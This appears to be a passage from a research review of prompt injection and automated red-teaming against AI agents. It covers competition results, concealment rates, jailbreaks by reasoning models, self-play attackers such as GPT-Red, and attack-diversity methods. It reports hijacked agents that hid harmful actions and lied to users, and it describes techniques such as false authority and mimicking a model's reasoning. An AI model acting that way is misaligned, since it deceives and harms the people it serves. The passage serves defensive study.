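An attacker can also design an instruction to survive rephrasing. Zha and Wang used language models to search for versions that kept their effect after another model summarised, paraphrased or shortened them. These versions kept more of the instructions to save and spread the text than ordinary versions did, but they don't report how much more. The exact wording was still easily lost, so mainly the meaning survived.

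None of these experiments measured the net effect of rewording, which would require counting the reworded copies that both passed a filter and still worked. In the earlier example, R<sub>0</sub> is 0.8 for exact copies with the filter in place. If rewording gets every copy past the filter but halves each copy's chance of being obeyed, R<sub>0</sub> rises to 1, the threshold at which an outbreak can sustain itself.

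The loss may also accumulate. If each rewording preserved 80% of the previous copy's chance of success, the average number of new infections per agent would be 1.6 in the first generation, then 1.28, 1.02 and 0.82, so the outbreak would start to shrink in the fourth generation. Copies that happened to lose less would infect more agents, which could slow the decline. Zhang and colleagues' five-step chains are too short to show whether the decline would slow.

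## How often does a hijacked agent hide the attack from its user?

A user who checks every outgoing email might notice a text worm, but many agents act without anyone checking. An agent may read dozens of documents and make many tool calls before it answers, and its user usually sees only the final reply. If that reply looks normal, the user has no reason to search the logs, change a password or cancel a payment.

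In one scenario from a recent competition, a user asked a shopping assistant to post a five-star product review. An attacker had planted an instruction among the existing reviews. The assistant posted a one-star review and told the user that it had posted the five-star one. The user could have discovered this only by checking the product page.

### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena competition is the largest test so far of whether attackers can hijack an agent without its user noticing. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, designed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and government AI institutes in the United Kingdom and the United States. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports the results for Gray Swan. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, competing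 for $40,000 in prizes. The 41 scenarios covered coding agents, agents that operate a computer through its screen, and agents with other tools, such as email assistants and smart-home controllers. Participants succeeded 8,648 times (3.2% of attempts). The 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the activity, so the results mostly measure what a small group of enthusiasts could do.

Participants wrote text that the agent would encounter during its task, for instance in a review or a code file. Two automated judges then assessed what the agent did. The first, an ordinary program, compared the agent's tool calls, commands or clicks with the expected ones to check whether it had taken the harmful action specified for the scenario. The second, a language model, received the conversation with the injected text removed and scored the agent's last turn from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria.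 Under the concealment criterion, the agent must not reveal that it had noticed a malicious instruction, so an attempt failed if the agent warned the user or asked for confirmation. Some scenarios also required the agent to give the user a false reason for its action. An attempt succeeded only if it passed both checks.

An agent could meet these criteria even if it told its user that it had run a destructive command, provided it presented the command as routine maintenance. An agent that believed the injected instruction was legitimate could also meet them, since it had noticed nothing to report. The second judge ignored the model's reasoning, so the results can't separate agents that knowingly misled their users from agents that were mistaken. The user is equally uninformed in both cases, but training a model to be honest might help with the first kind of agent and would do little for the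 second.

### How often the reply hid the attack

For the models with published figures, once an agent had taken the harmful action, its reply satisfied the second judge about a quarter to half of the time. For the three Claude models, the first column is calculated from the other two columns.

| Model | Attempts in which the agent took the harmful action | Share of those in which the reply also passed | Attack success rate, all attempts |
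|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16% | 53% | 8.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 3% | 42% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 3% | 37% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 2% | 24% | 0.5% |

The competition's headline rates therefore understate how often attackers gained control. If an agent emails a confidential file to a stranger and then admits it, the user can respond sooner, but the stranger already has the file. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 17 times as vulnerable as Claude Opus 4.5 by the final success rate, but only about eight times by harmful actions alone.

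Among the Claude models, those that resisted hijacking best also hid it least often. Amazon's models showed the opposite pattern. Nova 2 Lite was harder to hijack than the older Nova 1 Premier, but once it had taken the harmful action, its reply hid the attack 38% of the time, compared with 33% for Nova 1 Premier. Developers can't assume that a model trained to resist injections will also be open with its user when an attack succeeds.

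All these replies came from attacks that counted only if the agent concealed them from the user, and many of the injected texts asked it to do so. Participants told the agent to act silently in about 119,000 attempts, of which 3.0% succeeded, slightly less than the overall average. The attempts usually combined several techniques, so this rate doesn't isolate the effect of asking for silence. The competition also doesn't show how often an agent would hide an attack if the attacker didn't care about being noticed.

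### Differences between models

Every model failed at least some of the time. Participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, but failed to break Claude Opus 4.5 in 24 of them. The organisers used the other four scenarios in a pilot round.

The attack success rate also depended on the type of agent. It was 4.8% for agents with general tools, 3.1% for agents using a computer screen and 2.5% for coding agents. The organisers had built the coding scenarios from transcripts of real coding agents, so these scenarios may have looked more like the models' safety training. Gemini 2.5 Pro was especially vulnerable when using a computer screen, with 16.2% of attempts succeeding.

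More capable models were not reliably safer. The organisers compared attack success with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, and found a weak correlation of −0.31 that was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking both scored around 85% on the test, but attackers succeeded in 8.5% of attempts against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian concludes that a model's family predicts its robustness much better than its capability does. The data fit that conclusion, but 13 models are too few to confirm it. With a sample that small, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.74, a strong tendency for more capable models to be safer, to 0.29, a modest tendency in the other direction.

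After the competition, the organisers ran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all 13 models. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3-VL-235B, an open-weight model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports the same one-way pattern.

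This pattern matters because an attacker may not know which model the victim uses, or may want to avoid alerting the victim with failed attempts. Practising on a weak model that anyone can download would be poor preparation for attacking a strong one. Dziemian also concludes that someone who can break the most robust model can probably break every other model. The evidence for this is thinner, because participants often reused a successful approach with small changes, so the 44 attacks may represent far fewer distinct ideas. One participant contributed an entire family of nearly identical attacks, which presented the conversation as a simulation and worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

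Some attacks that had worked once failed when the organisers repeated them on the same model. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. A single test therefore doesn't reliably show whether an attack works, and the organisers had evaluated each competition attempt only once.

### What the competition's rules did to the figures

Several rules made the attackers' job easier than it would be in practice. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to produce. Someone who plants text on a website usually doesn't know what the visiting agent's user has asked for or what tools the agent has. The organisers also asked model providers to switch off any input and output filters, so the scores measure the models without a commercial product's other defences.

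Other rules also made it harder for attacks to succeed. The attacker had one chance per conversation to influence the agent and could not follow up if it hesitated. The organisers hid the models' names, so attackers could draw less on what they already knew about a particular model. The concealment requirement also disqualified many attacks that had achieved their harmful action.

Most models ran with reasoning turned off, and it isn't clear which way that moved the results. When the organisers repeated the successful attacks on Kimi K2, they worked 35% of the time without reasoning and 30% with it, but this was only one model, and Anthropic's later tests found effects in both directions. Imitating a model's own reasoning was the most successful technique in the competition, at 4.3%, which is consistent with Ye and colleagues' finding that models can mistake such text for their own thoughts.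 But most of these models weren't producing any reasoning for the text to blend in with, so the technique might work better or worse against a model that was.

The organisers describe the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. That is reasonable given what the attackers knew about the conversation, but the rates are averages over everything participants tried, including early experiments and ideas that never worked. An attacker who starts with proven attacks should do better. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% of all competition attempts succeeded, compared with 45% of the attacks in the later test, which had all worked on at least one model.

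### What happens over many attempts

A low success rate gives limited protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At Claude Opus 4.5's rate of 0.5%, an attacker would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and would need 139 attempts for an even chance. At Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of 8.5%, the attacker would need only eight attempts for an even chance and would almost certainly succeed at least once in 100.

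Dziemian uses similar reasoning to argue that 0.5% is a serious risk, because a deployed agent may process thousands of outside documents and messages a day. But the rate applies only to the malicious ones. An assistant that reads 2,000 messages a day, one of them malicious, faces a 0.5% daily chance of a hidden hijacking under the competition's conditions. Over a year, at the same rate, the chance would be 84%.

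Real attempts are not independent, so the formula's prediction can be far too high or far too low. One reason is that scenarios differ in difficulty. Suppose a model is immune in 95 of 100 scenarios and falls to 10% of attempts in the other five. The average attack success rate is 0.5%, and the formula predicts that 100 attempts at each scenario will break 39% of them. In fact, the attacker will almost certainly break all five vulnerable scenarios, which is 5% of the total.

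The competition shows this effect. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, or roughly 320 per scenario. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of succeeding and participants had spread their attempts evenly, about seven of the 37 scenarios would have survived, but 24 did. Uneven effort may explain part of the gap, but the model probably resisted attacks much better in some scenarios than in others.

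Success rates in published tests with repeated attempts are also lower than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a separate Gray Swan test that used very strong attacks. VentureBeat reports figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface as an agent with reasoning turned on. TechFeed, a Japanese technology news site, reports results for two later models.

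| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

The shortfall grows from modest to large as the number of attempts increases, as one would expect if attacks succeed early on the easy cases and the hard ones remain.

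Learning has the opposite effect. An attacker who sees why an attempt failed can improve the next one, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed. During the competition, the number of successes kept rising roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, and for some models it rose faster after participants found a reusable approach. Dziemian takes the lack of a plateau to mean that more effort always produced more breaks. That was true of the total, but participants could carry a working approach to new scenarios, so the total is weak evidence of whether any one well-defended scenario would eventually have been broken.

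Outside a competition, the attacker would also get less feedback. A person who sends malicious emails to a company learns that one worked when the stolen data arrives, but a failure may look the same whether the agent refused, a filter intervened or no agent read the message. Each attempt also gives the company another chance to notice. Concealment in the agent's reply helps the attacker only after a success, because an agent that resists an injection and warns its user exposes the attempt.

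### Scores since the competition

The models in the competition are now old. Gray Swan planned to repeat the competition every quarter with new scenarios and models, and developers have used material from the project to test later releases. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, November 2026) lists the Arena and a separate public challenge, which paid people to find injections, among the outside evaluations of Reflection's open-weight model Beam before its release.

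Anthropic has reported the clearest progress. TechFeed describes a benchmark that Anthropic developed with Gray Swan and the British and American institutes, with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks chosen because they work widely. It replaced an older benchmark on which Claude models had scored almost perfectly. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result until then on a Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark. Claude Opus 5 followed in July with the 2.0% after 15 attempts shown in the table, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model roughly matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test it includes.

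Opus 4.8 may be more resistant than Opus 4.5, even though its 0.5% in this benchmark matches Opus 4.5's rate in the competition, because the benchmark leaves out the failed experiments that lowered the competition's rates. The benchmark is also a fixed collection of attacks, and a new model may resist those without resisting fresh ones. Opus 4.8 did far worse against attackers who adapted their injections, especially in web browsing. The settings differ, but a gap that large is a good reason not to read the 0.5% as a determined attacker's chance of success.

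Some of the lowest attack success rates depend on additional safeguards. VentureBeat reports that these reduced the success rate of single attempts against Opus 4.8 in coding from 7.03% to 2.09%. For Opus 4.6 in the graphical interface, they reduced the rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, which would still leave a persistent attacker with better than even odds.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that a browser agent resisted every attack in 129 scenarios. Without additional safeguards, about 4% of adaptive attempts against Opus 5 in the browser had succeeded, so the agent that resisted every attack presumably had those safeguards. The result is a large improvement, but it doesn't show that the problem is solved. Even if attackers could break 2.3% of similar scenarios, a test of 129 would have no successful attacks about one time in 20.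 Other attackers may also find approaches that the testers did not.

Results for other companies' models are less detailed. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when the injection came directly through chat, but failed more often when it came through tools and outside content, the usual route for attacking an agent. The security vendor PromptArmor says in *FrontierBreach* that its benchmark is the only one it knows of in which attacks have succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. If so, Gemini 4 is much more robust than Gemini 2.5 Pro was, but PromptArmor is advertising its benchmark, so the claim needs outside confirmation.

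The Anthropic and OpenAI scores above all predate the November 2026 releases of Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2. The Fable 5.2 system card has a section on prompt injection in agents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, explains that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, mainly for biology and cybersecurity. If the model is tested for resistance to injections without those safeguards, the results should therefore apply to both products, while results for either product would also depend on its safeguards.

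## How well do models generate and improve attacks on other models?

The attackers in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena were people, who studied how a model responded and changed their text accordingly. Language models can now attack each other the same way.

The first jailbreaks were prompts that people wrote and refined by trial and error. By 2022, researchers were using language models to write test prompts in bulk, and in 2023 they began searching automatically for strings of characters that made a model comply when added to a harmful request. Many of these searches needed access to the target's parameters. *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026) points out that the strings were also gibberish, which a filter for unnatural text can easily catch. Later in 2023, methods called PAIR and TAP had a second language model write attacks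 in ordinary prose. More recent projects use reinforcement learning to train models specifically to attack. The model makes many attempts, and training makes the kinds that earn a reward more likely.

Most of the later methods, including Chain-of-Thought Hijacking and AutoRAN, use a feedback loop. The attacking model receives a goal and proposes an attack. The target replies, and in some versions a third model, the judge, scores how close the reply came to the goal. The attacking model reads the result, revises the attack and tries again until it succeeds or runs out of attempts.

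### Reasoning models as jailbreakers

Hagendorff and colleagues tested whether ordinary reasoning models could run this loop without special training. They gave four models (DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B) harmful requests and instructions to get another model to answer them over ten turns. Each attacker tried 70 requests, in seven categories such as cybercrime and weapons, on each of nine targets, for a total of 2,520 conversations. Three judge models scored every reply from 0 to 5, with 5 reserved for guidance detailed enough for a layperson to follow.

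The preprint *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025) is best known for its overall success rate of 97.14%, the percentage of requests that reached the maximum score. The researchers pooled all 36 pairings of attacker and target, and counted a request as a success if any pairing reached the maximum in any of its ten replies. Each request therefore had up to 360 chances to succeed, and 68 of the 70 requests did.

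The figure therefore doesn't mean that 97% of the conversations ended in a jailbreak, or that an attacker would succeed 97% of the time against any particular model. Few individual replies received the maximum score. The share was highest for cybercrime, at 7.89%, and lowest for drugs, at 2.31%.

The share of the 70 requests that drew a maximum-score answer ranged from 2.86% (two requests) for Claude 4 Sonnet to 90% for DeepSeek-V3. It was about a third for Llama 3.1 70B and o4-mini, 61% for GPT-4o, and 71% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 30B. These figures also pool results across the four attackers, so a request counted against a target if any of them succeeded.

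The attackers differed almost as much. For 90% of the requests, DeepSeek-R1 got a maximum-score answer from at least one target. Grok 3 Mini did so for 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash for 71% and Qwen3 235B for only 13%. Qwen3 often told the target which tactics it would use, and sometimes confused its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes recognised that it had succeeded and then refused to continue, citing safety. Grok 3 Mini kept asking for more detail.

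Two control experiments suggest that the attacks succeeded because of the conversation. When the researchers put the requests directly to the targets, even DeepSeek-V3 gave a maximum-score answer to only three of the 70. When they used DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, as the attacker on a random subset of the requests, four of 900 replies reached the maximum. They conclude that reasoning is essential to the attack, but a test of one non-reasoning model can't establish that. Reasoning is also clearly not sufficient, because Qwen3 235B's average score was lower than DeepSeek-V3's.

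The study also describes the attackers as autonomous, which is more true of their conversations than of their strategy. The researchers had refined the attackers' instructions through extensive testing, and those instructions listed persuasive techniques. The attackers mostly used these techniques, such as flattery and claims of an educational purpose, and showed little creativity beyond them. The concern about cheap jailbreaking is still reasonable, because someone without expertise could reuse the instructions.

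Hagendorff and colleagues warn of an "alignment regression", in which more capable models become better at breaking the safety training of others. Their data are a single snapshot of models from 2024 and 2025, and defenders improve too. Claude 4 Sonnet, one of the newer targets, resisted nearly every attack. Attaching a fixed safety reminder to every message the target received also helped. With the reminder, five of 900 attempts by DeepSeek-R1 reached the maximum score, and its average score fell from 1.84 to 0.86. The researchers didn't measure whether the reminder made the target less useful for harmless requests, or test it against an attacker that knew about it.

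### One round or fifteen

Many safety tests give the attacker only one attempt, although a ten-turn conversation allows several. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measured how much the extra attempts matter. Its benchmark has 21 scenarios in which a model does a job such as reviewing code, sorting support tickets or assessing a supplier, and the attacker controls part of what the model reads. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender. Each pairing played every scenario five times, for 945 contests in all. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see its earlier attempts and the defender's replies. The defender had no memory of earlier rounds, as if the attacker had opened a new session each time.

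| Defender | Contests lost in the first round | Contests lost within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

These figures come from the full paper of July 2026. The ICML 2026 abstract of *Adaptive Adversaries* gives the same 0% to 1% for the first round, but 8.3% to 19.0% for 15 rounds. In both versions, all three models would have looked almost invulnerable in a test that stopped after one round. The number of successes was still rising at the fifteenth round, so a longer test would probably have found more.

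The table alone doesn't show that the attackers learned anything. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 15 attempts would succeed at least once 14% of the time, which is close to Gemini's result. An attacker may also use the first of its 15 rounds to probe. Jain and colleagues ran a separate experiment on three scenarios, giving every attacker 15 attempts but letting only some see what had happened in earlier ones. The attackers with that history won 13 of 36 contests, and those without it won none.

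This is strong evidence that feedback matters, at least in those scenarios. In two of the 13 wins, the defender had approved code that the attacker had already repaired, but excluding those two wins hardly changes the result. In a different setting, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI also found that an attacking model that refined its work over successive queries succeeded more often than one that spent the same number of queries on independent attempts. The gap widened as the number of queries grew.

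Memory also helps the defender. In another experiment by Jain and colleagues, attackers won 31 of 54 contests when the defender forgot each round and 17 of 54 when it remembered earlier rounds. When the researchers adapted the attacker's instructions to a continuing conversation, the attacker won only eight. An attacker who can start a new session for every attempt avoids this disadvantage, but a service that recognises repeated attempts from the same source might regain some of the defender's advantage.

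Claude Opus 4.6 was the strongest attacker, winning 53 of its 315 contests, compared with 38 for Gemini and 17 for GPT-5.4. This ranking may partly reflect how willing each model was to write attacks, since models can refuse. Together, the three attackers found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful attacks on each defender as the best attacker found alone. But they also had three times as many contests, so the gain may come from the extra attempts as well as from differences between the models.

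Opus and Gemini had opposite weaknesses, which the averages don't show. In a larger follow-up with 60 contests per defender in each scenario, Opus gave away a previous user's password in 30, compared with six for GPT-5.4 and three for Gemini. When the attacker invoked false authority to get a research paper accepted, Gemini gave in 26 times, GPT-5.4 once and Opus never. An extra paragraph instructing the defender to distrust late additions that contradicted earlier material stopped the false-authority attacks in the tests but made no difference to the password leaks.

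Attacks that worked on one model also rarely worked on others. Successful attacks replayed unchanged worked 67% of the time on the same model and 12% of the time on a different one. Where attacks did transfer, they did so mainly in one direction, as in the Arena. Attacks found against GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 replays, while those found against Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in six of 114.

The benchmark is less reliable as a ranking of defenders. The difference between Opus and GPT-5.4 could easily be due to chance, and it reverses if failure is defined more broadly to include protected information anywhere in the reply. The defenders also had no real tools, so they could write that they had approved a payment or unlocked a door without anything happening.

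### GPT-Red

OpenAI built GPT-Red to attack its own models before outsiders do and to provide training material for future models. Wallace and colleagues started from GPT-5.5 and gave it about as much reinforcement learning as OpenAI's recent production models receive. They describe this as the largest safety training run ever documented.

GPT-Red, the attacker, and a group of defenders train against each other through self-play. In each round, the software takes an ordinary task, such as researching a question on the web, and gives GPT-Red a harmful goal and one place to write, such as a search result. GPT-Red can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final version. Automatic checks reject any attack that changes something a real outsider could not control. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns a reward for both resisting the attack and finishing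 the user's task, because a defender rewarded only for resisting could learn to stop working whenever it suspects an attack.

Training then updates both GPT-Red and the defenders. Once the defenders learn to resist an attack, that attack stops earning rewards, so GPT-Red has to find another. In smaller experiments, Wallace and colleagues found that defenders became robust faster, and ended up more robust, when the attacker trained alongside them than when it stayed fixed. Later versions of the attacker were also better at breaking nearly every version of the defender, so the attacker was not simply forgetting old attacks as it learned new ones.

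To compare GPT-Red with people, the researchers took scenarios from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, removed the human-written attacks and had models write new ones against GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human red-teamers when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and considerably better when it could query the defender. GPT-Red did best, beating the human red-teamers by a wide margin.

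The comparison favours GPT-Red in some respects. It could practise on the model it was about to attack, while the Arena's participants didn't know which model they faced. Wallace and colleagues say the result doesn't make GPT-Red universally better than people, who may think of scenarios or kinds of attack it wouldn't. But the result shows that a model can do a well-defined part of the job, writing an effective text for a known goal and place, better than the people who had done it before.

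GPT-Red also attacked a working system, a vending-machine business in OpenAI's office that an AI agent from the company Andon Labs runs over Slack. It had a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. In a separate test on ten data-theft scenarios, a GPT-5.5 that had not been trained to attack matched GPT-Red on the easy ones, then stopped making progress while GPT-Red continued to improve.

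GPT-Red has had less training on images, long conversations and jailbreaks than on text injections. During training, it usually saw the user's latest message and often received the probabilities the defender had assigned to its words, which can show whether a failed attack was close to working. An outsider would lack this information, so GPT-Red's success rates are a better measure of the defenders' remaining weaknesses than of what an outsider would achieve. That suits its purpose, and training on its attacks made GPT-5.6 more resistant.

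### One strategy in many wordings

In early experiments, Wallace and colleagues trained the attacker against only one defender, and it often settled on a narrow class of strategies, a problem called mode collapse. This follows from what the training rewards. Suppose an attacker writes a batch of eight attacks, six using a familiar trick and two using new ideas, and only four of the familiar ones work. A common form of reinforcement learning compares each attack's reward (1 for success, 0 for failure) with the batch average of 0.5, then makes the four successes more likely and the four failures less likely. Both new ideas failed, so the attacker becomes less likely to try them again and more likely to use the familiar trick.

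An attacking model is rewarded no more for a new strategy that works than for repeating an old one, so training does little to encourage exploration. Developers have tried adding a bonus for variety, but the usual bonuses measure differences in wording. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attacking model called RL-Hammer received its bonus by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text at the beginning, without changing its strategy.

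OpenAI's remedy was to train GPT-Red against many defenders with different weaknesses, since no single strategy works on all of them. An early version trained against nine defenders found attacks that often failed when the researchers tried them on another defender, which suggests that it had tailored each attack to a particular defender. But the evidence that GPT-Red's attacks are diverse is mostly the researchers' reading of them rather than a count of distinct strategies.

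*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) provides such a count. It uses a catalogue of 34 injection techniques, divided into 132 finer types. The tool, AutoPI, has a language model write an attack of every type for each scenario and then rework the ones that fail. Damianakis and Psounis compared it with other automated attackers on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks for agents. The other attackers included Climbing the Hill, which learns by reinforcement against increasingly robust targets, and PIMiner, which builds up a library of strategies. They also ran AutoPI in a second mode that only refines one attack already known to work well.

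| Attacker, against Qwen3.6-35B | Techniques that succeeded at least once | Scenarios broken at equal computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, trying every type | 31 of 34 | 42.9% |
| AutoPI, refining one known attack | 20 of 34 | 68.2% |
| PIMiner | 22 of 34 | 57.3% |
| Climbing the Hill | 21 of 34 | 84.1% |

Climbing the Hill's attacker broke the most scenarios but used one of the narrowest ranges of techniques, and over 99% of its successful attacks included a claim of authority. The best evidence of a trade-off between breaking more scenarios and finding more techniques comes from AutoPI's two modes, which used the same models to write attacks. Each mode had 529 attempts per scenario. The mode that refined one attack broke 67% of the scenarios, while the mode that tried every type broke 43% but found 11 more techniques that worked.

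AutoPI leads in variety, but by less than the table suggests. It has an advantage because it searches with the same catalogue that Damianakis and Psounis use to measure variety. To limit this advantage, they showed the models that labelled each attack only its text. They also measured how different the texts were without using the catalogue, and AutoPI scored higher on the harder scenarios but not overall. When they compared equal numbers of successful attacks, AutoPI covered about 23 techniques, PIMiner 20 and Climbing the Hill 17.

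Too few attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 5.5, a stronger target, to rank the attackers. Damianakis and Psounis report that AutoPI had a 20% to 50% higher success rate than its rivals, but it succeeded in only six of 97 scenarios, compared with five, and in six of a subset of 57, compared with four. The known attack that AutoPI starts from had already succeeded in four.

### What repetition does to a test

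An attacker that uses only a few techniques can make a model look safer than it is. A model is only as robust as its resistance to the technique that works best against it, so a test that leaves out that technique will overestimate the model's robustness.

An attacker that can use any technique may still underuse the best one. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google DeepMind test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts. When Google limited the attacker to a single family of techniques, the model resisted in 36%. The general attacker could have used that family too, but evidently didn't use it enough.

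A success rate can also rise while a test becomes less informative. In results that Damianakis and Psounis cite from another tool, ASPIRE, a search that focused on what already worked succeeded 45.5% of the time and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while one that focused on exploring succeeded 40% of the time and found 81. A developer would learn much more about what to repair from the second search.

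### What repetition does to training

Developers also train models on successful attacks, so a narrow collection can leave the next model with the same gaps. He and colleagues tested this by having two attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, each collect injections that worked against a small model on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282. The researchers then trained the model on each collection separately and tested each resulting model against three kinds of attack not included in its training. They repeated the experiment with Llama-8B and with two training methods, reinforcement learning and teaching the model to copy examples of correct behaviour.

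The table shows how many of 40 test tasks the most successful of the three attacks hijacked after training. The last column is for PIPETTE, the researchers' own system.

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, copying examples | 6 | 5 | 1 |
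| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-8B, copying examples | 6 | 8 | 2 |

The larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four settings. Zorz (2026) focused on this result in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, his 20 November report for Help Net Security. He rightly calls the test small and tough, since the researchers chose 40 tasks on which simple attacks had already hijacked an unprotected Qwen3-4B. Only one of the three differences is large, and the other two are just one task and two tasks. The experiment therefore shows that a bigger collection doesn't guarantee a better defence, but not that it usually makes the defence worse.

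PIPETTE's own results point the same way. It collected more successful attacks than either rival and still produced the strongest defence in every setting, so volume does no harm if the attacks are varied. It uses a language model to sort successful attacks by strategy, and pays the attacker a bonus for strategies it has not used before:

bonus = *s* × (1 − *E*)

Here *s* is 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it failed, and *E* runs from 0 to 1 depending on how fully the strategies already collected explain the attack. A successful attack that mostly repeats known strategies, with *E* = 0.9, gets a bonus of 0.1, and a largely new one with *E* = 0.2 gets 0.8. A failed attack gets no bonus, so the attacker can't get one by writing nonsense. The system updates its list of strategies during training and keeps the old ones, which stops the attacker from returning to an earlier trick after it falls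 out of use.

He and colleagues used the same measure to check whether the other attackers had stopped finding new strategies, by scoring how well each attacker's growing collection explained a separate family of attacks. For Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, PISmith's stopped improving early, and PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. This is consistent with the other attackers repeating strategies. But a language model assigned the scores, and the researchers have not checked them against human judgement. The collections also differed in size and in how the attackers sampled the tasks, so He and colleagues don't claim that limited variety was the only cause.

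Other evidence supports the link between variety and robustness. Damianakis and Psounis describe an experiment in which adding machine-generated attacks that clustered around two templates raised the success rate of an unfamiliar kind of attack from 25.7% to 30.7%. They also report that when Anthropic trained a model to recognise injections in tool results, early versions became more likely to obey instructions hidden in text a user had pasted. Damianakis and Psounis have not trained a model on AutoPI's attacks, so we don't yet know whether its broader coverage would produce a better defence.

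PIPETTE also trains the defending agent to check whether the material it has just read contains an instruction and whether each action it plans serves the user's request. Ordinary training on attacks can make an agent abandon legitimate work. After learning to copy examples based on RL-Hammer's attacks, Llama-8B completed 15% of harmless tasks, down from 40%. With PIPETTE, it completed 41%, and Qwen3-4B's completion rate rose from 62% to 65%.

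PIPETTE cut the average success rate of prewritten attacks on AgentDojo from 33% to 0.5% for Qwen3-4B and from 13% to 0.4% for Llama-8B. The researchers also ran two automated searches that revised attacks up to about 250 times per task. One came from *The Attacker Moves Second*, a study of how published defences fare against determined attackers. The table gives the share of the 40 difficult tasks that the more successful search hijacked.

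| Model | No added defence | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 17.5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70% | 5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 92.5% | 10% |

These are large improvements, and Qwen3.6-27B and gpt-oss-20b still completed almost as many harmless tasks as before. But the protection reduced how often Qwen3.6-27B finished the user's task under attack, from 97.5% to about 90%.

The searches used a small, four-billion-parameter model to write attacks and gave it no information about how PIPETTE works. A stronger attacker with that information might do better. PIPETTE also collected its training attacks from the unprotected model in a single pass, so those attacks could not expose weaknesses that appear only after training has changed the model. He and colleagues leave repeated rounds to future work, and note that a hardened model might give the attacker too few successes to learn from.

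## Why does signature-based detection fail, and what can detection still catch?

The thousands of injections that RL-Hammer and PISmith collected would need to share some wording for a signature to block them. Antivirus programs have had the same problem for decades.

### How a signature works

To make a signature, an analyst takes samples of an attack and looks for a feature that every copy has and that harmless files almost never have. The analyst turns the feature into a rule, checks that it doesn't match a set of harmless files, and sends it to scanners on customers' computers. A scanner then searches each new file or network message for the feature. Matching is fast because the scanner doesn't have to work out what the file does.

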